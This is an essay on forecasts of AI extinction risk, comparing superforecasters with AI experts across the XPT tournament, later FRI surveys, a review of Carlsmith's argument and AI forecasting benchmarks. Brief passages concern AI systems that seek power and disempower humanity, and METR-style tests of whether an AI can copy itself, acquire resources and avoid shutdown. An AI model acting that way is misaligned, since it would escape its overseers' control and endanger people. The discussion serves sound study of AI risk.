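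The first observation is weak evidence of bias, because someone who thinks AI will be dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should give an alarming forecast for 2100 and an ordinary one for 2024. The second is better evidence, but people who misjudge their colleagues can still judge AI accurately.

There may also have been little debate. Participants who commented on FRI's announcement recalled teams of about a dozen people, most of them anonymous, who left hasty notes in comment threads. One often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the question by the time the reply came. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth.

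The XPT's results are compatible with the GJP's finding that teams make forecasts more accurate, because a team can become more accurate without its members agreeing, and nobody can yet score the forecasts for 2100. But the GJP's teams soon learned whether they had been right, and sharing news, as they did, would do little to settle how an AI more capable than any human would behave. The GJP's results therefore give little reason to think that discussion corrected any mistakes the XPT's participants made about AI.

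### Which group to trust

The superforecasters had shown that they could forecast accurately, but only on questions that resolved within about two years. The experts did not need a forecasting record to take part. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their beliefs about existential risk. If the same skill led people to low estimates of AI risk, the most accurate participants should have given lower estimates than the rest.

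A second argument for the superforecasters comes from reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's forecasts. Those who scored best gave lower estimates of every risk, both overall and within each group. Among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, the median estimate of the chance of AI extinction was 0.088%. Some evidence suggests that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also do well on short-range questions.

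However, people tend to assume that others think as they do. Someone who believes the risk is 30% will probably guess too high when predicting the median, and someone close to the median will guess well without any special insight. The superforecasters were also better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, not at predicting experts. They belong to a small community whose members have spent years discussing forecasts, so their scores may reflect how well they know one another.

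The experts' main advantage is their greater knowledge of the technology, which matters most for questions such as how fast AI will improve or whether training can reliably control what it does. Whether AI causes extinction also depends on how governments would respond, how armies would fight and how survivors would feed themselves. Machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of these subjects, and a good geopolitical forecaster may know more about them.

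AI has no good reference class, which also helps the experts' case because it makes the superforecasters' habit of taking the outside view less useful. But this doesn't show that the experts have a better method, and nobody has tested whether experts' reasoning from theory gives accurate probabilities for unprecedented events.

I-beams and bridges come with tested safety margins; these estimates do not, and yet the choice between the groups can decide a policy.

 

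In his study of biological risk, Clancy estimates that the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' figures should not want science to go faster if they value the future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Under the superforecasters' figures, that threshold is far higher. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. Ezra Karger, who led the XPT, was more guarded in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He said FRI wanted to make both groups' beliefs visible, and that both might be wrong.

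### Who took part, and how FRI asked

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members regard AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. With fewer members in the sample, the experts' median would probably have been lower, but not necessarily more accurate. Some people join the movement after studying the arguments and finding them convincing, while others absorb the belief from their friends, and the XPT's data can't be used to distinguish the two groups.

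Dropout also makes the sample harder to interpret, since 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts left before the end. The experts who stayed were willing to spend months debating extinction risk, and they may have taken it more seriously than those who left. The most knowledgeable experts may also have been the busiest and left first.

In a separate survey, FRI asked the public for the chance of extinction. The median answer was 5% when the survey asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when it asked for odds. The odds version also seems to have given more examples of very rare events, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

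An FRI employee replied to critics that the tournament's participants were probably less susceptible to the effect, since many experts already had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but a much smaller effect would still matter. An effect one-sixth the size on a logarithmic scale would divide an estimate by about 9.5, enough to turn the experts' 3% into roughly the superforecasters' 0.38%. The public survey can't show whether either group would have moved that far. Mellers lists a related 2026 working paper, written with Tetlock and Li, on whether framing can reverse people's policy preferences even in apocalyptic scenarios.

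Some critics object to asking for a single probability. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Reporting both numbers shows how much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many stars the die has. A range would describe most people's knowledge of AI risk more accurately than 3% does, but a government would still have to decide how to act on it.

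### How much the averaging matters

The XPT's headline figures are medians, and other ways of combining the same forecasts can give very different results. Unlike the GJP, the XPT did not extremize its forecasts. As an illustration, extremizing with a = 2 would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into about 0.0015% and the experts' 3% into about 0.1%. The experts' figure would then be about 66 times the superforecasters', instead of eight times. With a = 0.5, which would suit overconfident forecasters, the figures would become about 5.8% and 15%. There are no resolved questions about extinction from which to estimate a.

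Even without extremizing, someone who trusts both groups equally has to choose how to combine their estimates. The ordinary average of 0.38% and 3% is about 1.7%, while averaging the log-odds gives about 1.1%. The choice between a mean and a median can matter more. In FRI's next study, 11 sceptics began with a median estimate of 0.1% and a mean of 0.54%. The mean was higher because a few sceptics gave much higher figures than the rest.

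### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

Critics of the XPT, including the blogger Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had never properly engaged with the arguments about AI. FRI tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who strongly disagreed about the risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and explained their reasons well. FRI found the 11 concerned participants mainly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

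This time the two sides engaged properly, reading background material, debating online and holding about 35 one-hour video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that the two sides could describe each other's arguments well.

The sceptics and the concerned group still disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined such a catastrophe as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The result makes it unlikely that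 a lack of time or understanding explains most of the disagreement, at least among people chosen for holding firm views.

When FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' medians were 1% and 32%, so the disagreement was not mainly about whether a few people would survive.

The participants and FRI also looked for "cruxes", meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the longer-term risk, and came up with about 250. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

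The reduction is small partly because people's estimates have to be consistent. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing, and would raise her estimate to 3.4% if it did. If the sign doesn't appear, her estimate must fall to about 0.4%, since 0.2 × 3.4% + 0.8 × 0.4% = 1%. She can expect to change her mind a lot only if she already thinks a dramatic warning is fairly likely.

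Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. But when FRI asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make life very bad for most people within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

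The Forecasting Research Institute traced much of the remaining disagreement to broader views about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. They distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. The concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of humans drove many less intelligent species to extinction. Neither starting point is foolish, and short-term forecasting results reveal little about which one applies to AI.

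### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, had split the case for AI risk into six steps, each assuming the earlier ones are true. His argument concerns AI systems that can plan, understand their situation and seek power in ways their makers did not intend. Open Philanthropy recommended a $231,000 contract for Good Judgment Inc. to have superforecasters review his argument. They first gave their estimates separately, then discussed them as a team and made final updates in May 2023.

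| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 90% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
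| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Multiplying their probabilities for those steps gives a 42% chance that people will have strong reasons to use powerful AI that is hard to make safe, compared with Carlsmith's 21%. Their lower overall figure comes entirely from the last three steps, where they thought people would probably prevent the worst failures or recover from them. Their knowledge of politics and institutions may help them judge these later steps, but past crises did not involve an opponent that could outthink the people trying to contain it.

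Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives about 0.2%, but their overall estimate was 1%. The two figures don't have to match, because different people can be pessimistic about different steps. Forecasters may also find it hard to imagine that every earlier step has already happened, and so underestimate the probability of later ones. With probabilities this small, a change in how someone asks the question can affect the estimate as much as a new argument.

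Carlsmith lowered his estimate somewhat but was not persuaded by most of the written reviews. He also thought the last step was partly an ethical question, since forecasters had to judge whether permanent rule by AI would be a catastrophe. Someone who accepts the superforecasters' answers to the first five steps, but is certain that losing control forever would be a catastrophe, would get a total of about 0.5% rather than 0.2%.

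## How the tournament's AI forecasts compare with what happened

By the summer of 2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions, by FRI's count, had answers. The 38 covered AI, nuclear and biological weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. FRI apparently gets 172 by counting each deadline of the original 59 questions separately.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. All of these groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

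Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The rules were hard to beat because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which fits the GJP's findings on aggregation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule and no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

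The superforecasters and the experts both overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, where the superforecasters made the larger error. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

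| Test | What it measures | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics competitions | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | Understanding of passages thousands of words long | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | Six very hard problems from the leading contest for school students | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

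### What the four results are worth as evidence

The last column is the likelihood ratio, the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'. It measures how far each result should shift someone's trust towards the experts. If the four results were independent, the combined ratio would be about 65 to 1. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally would then be more than 98% sure that the experts understood AI progress better.

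But the four results are not independent. Companies raised the scores on all four tests in similar ways, with larger language models, more computing power and, later, training in step-by-step reasoning, so anyone who underestimated those methods in 2022 was likely to be wrong on all four. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results happening, but probably none of them believed the chance was that low. A superforecaster who had learned in 2022 that AI would win Olympiad gold within three years would surely have raised her forecast for the easier MATH problems.

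If all four results reflect the same surprise about language models, they should count only once, and the evidence favours the experts by perhaps 2:1 to 4:1. At 3:1, someone who had trusted the groups equally would now be 75% confident in the experts. The right figure is probably near this end of the range, though the Olympiad result may deserve some extra weight because its problems are much harder than those in the other three.

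The climate results are another reason for caution, because they suggest that specialists may generally expect too much of their own field. If so, the AI experts could have done better than the superforecasters because AI happened to advance quickly, rather than because they understood it better.

### Do the results discredit the low risk estimates?

Some people conclude that the superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk are now worthless. Several XPT teams defended low estimates partly by doubting that existing methods would lead to human-level AI, and that argument is much weaker than it was in 2022.

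Even so, the results justify only a modest change in the estimate. Suppose someone trusted both groups equally and averaged their figures of 0.38% and 3% to get 1.7%. If she now trusts the experts three times as much, her estimate rises to 2.3%. Even if she trusts them 65 times as much, it stays just below 3%, because the experts' median was 3%.

This calculation also assumes that being right about benchmarks is equally good evidence of being right about extinction. The superforecasters' answers after the tournament suggest otherwise. Even when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070, their median probability of extinction was only a sixth of the AI experts'. Correcting the superforecasters' view of AI progress would therefore bring them closer to the experts but leave most of the disagreement.

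The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the more accurate participants did not hold different views about the risk from the less accurate ones. This is a weak test of judgement about AI, since the accuracy score also depends on subjects such as the price of hydrogen. But it does not support the claim that better forecasters worry more, or the claim that they worry less.

Others conclude the opposite, that mistakes about capabilities are weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. This view has some merit. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) looks back at *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, two years after his review of the GJP. Most of the scenario's technical predictions held up, including chatbots that write notes to themselves and then act as agents, but most of its political and cultural predictions did not. An AI catastrophe would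 depend on how governments and companies behave as well as on the technology, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks may not make someone good at forecasting catastrophe.

Experts' estimates of the risk from AI rise with its capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. By these estimates, someone who wrongly expected slow progress could underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

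The two figures happen to be close to the XPT's estimates of the same kind of catastrophe, 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts. The XPT groups' answers about AGI by 2070 rule out speed as their main disagreement.

### When the XPT's participants expected advanced AI

XPT participants also forecast when advanced AI would arrive, and Hadshar (2023) reports their answers in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* For one question, they predicted the date of the first AI system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against a determined questioner, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046.

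Another question was whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, would affirm that AGI existed. The superforecasters' median forecast was 1% by 2030 and 20.5% by 2050, while the AI experts' was 9% and 46%. Only five AI experts answered, so one person could have changed their median a lot. Among experts of all kinds, the median for 2030 was 3%.

If Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists, the result will favour the AI experts over the superforecasters by 9 to 1, more than any of the four tests did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will be favoured by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 / 0.91).

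The participants' answers also depended heavily on the question. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters' median estimate was a 13% chance that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour or would transform the economy as deeply. About 26% put the chance at 50% or more, yet about 38% agreed that AGI would arrive within 50 years. They also gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100, even though the second period includes the first. Hadshar notes that this survey offered no rewards for accuracy. The inconsistencies suggest that many participants had no settled view of when AI would transform the economy, so a precise date such as 2060 deserves little weight.

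### How superforecasters' expectations have changed

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the regular surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public that FRI has run since 2025. In the spring of 2026 the panel, known as LEAP, answered a question about AGI, defined fairly strictly as a commercially available AI system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. More than half of the panel would also have to agree that such a system existed.

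According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster and the median expert each gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does, the superforecasters' median year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. The superforecasters' answers therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, half of the 80% chance that it arrives before 2100.

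That is still about twice the probability that the XPT's superforecasters gave to Bostrom's affirmation by 2050. The questions and the forecasters differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI much later than experts did, but on this question they now expect it slightly sooner than experts do.

LEAP measured the change more directly by asking the same question twice. It used the writer Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average level that superforecasters expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The comparison covers only people who answered both times, so changes in the panel's membership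 can't explain the increases.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Kokotajlo, expects much faster progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI would probably become so good at research in 2027 that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

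| Forecast | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | One AI system passes four tests | Superforecasters 2060, AI experts 2046 |
| XPT, 2022 | Nick Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | Superforecasters 1%, AI experts 9% |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | 80% by 2100; if so, superforecasters 2047, experts 2050 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI outperforms top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

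Differences in definition don't explain the gap between the last two rows. The AI Futures Project's definition requires better performance than LEAP's, yet the project expects AI to meet it about two decades earlier. LEAP's cost limit and panel vote could add some delay, but hardly that much.

New evidence may explain part of the difference. Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on a report by METR, the AI testing organisation, which LEAP's panellists could not have seen in the spring. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up this large had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive model used by Lifland's group. The group took this as a reason to shorten its forecasts. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure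 from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so a forecast that relies so heavily on this estimate could soon change again.

Recent results suggest that superforecasters still underestimate how quickly AI capabilities improve. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked superforecasters and experts to forecast the longest software tasks that an AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours, and the median expert 3.4. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model.

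Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a member of the panel, found the same pattern elsewhere. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he compared 18 months of forecasts with the outcomes and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. AI researchers also expected much slower progress in mathematics than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

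Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and many of them concern benchmarks that rose together, so they are no more independent than the XPT's four results. He also found that most forecasters had been right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment yet, which gives some support to the view that society will change more slowly than the technology.

### The newest estimates of risk

In May and June 2026, LEAP ran a survey on the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 70% for superforecasters, 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In the XPT, by contrast, superforecasters had given lower estimates than experts for nearly every danger. But an event that kills 50 people is very different from extinction. The panellists most often expected such an event to come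 from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

In the spring survey, about 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts.

FRI's summary of the survey gives only the experts' medians for catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. People who cite superforecasters on the risk of human extinction from AI still mostly use the XPT's figure of 0.38%, which comes from forecasts that closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

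### Do AI systems now match superforecasters?

AI systems have themselves become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares them with superforecasters. Half of the comparison is based on "dataset" questions, which a program generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and half on "market" questions taken from prediction platforms. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model, and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

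AI systems may have matched superforecasters sooner than predicted. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The remaining difference is too small to separate from luck with the questions resolved so far, but this does not prove that the systems are as good as superforecasters.

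Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of the GJP and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that FRI last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024. AI systems now answer different questions, so FRI has to adjust the scores for question difficulty, and it acknowledges that the adjustment grows less reliable over time. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. This is a serious objection because teamwork and frequent updating were closely associated with accuracy in the GJP.

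The company also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they can see. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that copies a good market will score well even if it cannot forecast questions that have no market.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids relying on old human forecasts by having its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin had been about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. These results make it hard to argue that people have more than a small lead on short-term questions, which are the kind Metaculus uses.

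AI progress seems to be an exception for both kinds of forecaster. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, shortly before OpenAI published a solution to one. He adds that the AI systems FRI tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, than on ordinary ones. Policymakers would need good answers to conditional questions, such as how much a treaty would reduce the risk from AI.

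Even if AI systems matched superforecasters on questions that resolve within months, neither would have a track record on anything like extinction. Similar estimates of extinction risk from the two would add little confidence in either, because language models learn from text that includes human forecasters' opinions and arguments.

AI systems could still help with estimating small probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes an AI forecast that took five minutes and cost $8, compared with the weeks and tens of thousands of dollars a team of superforecasters might need. At that price, researchers could collect thousands of forecasts about unrelated rare events, such as bank failures or dam collapses, and check whether events given a 1% chance happen about 1% of the time. Passing this test would show that a system can estimate small probabilities for kinds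 of events that have happened before, but it would remain unclear whether the system could do so for AI extinction, which has no past cases.
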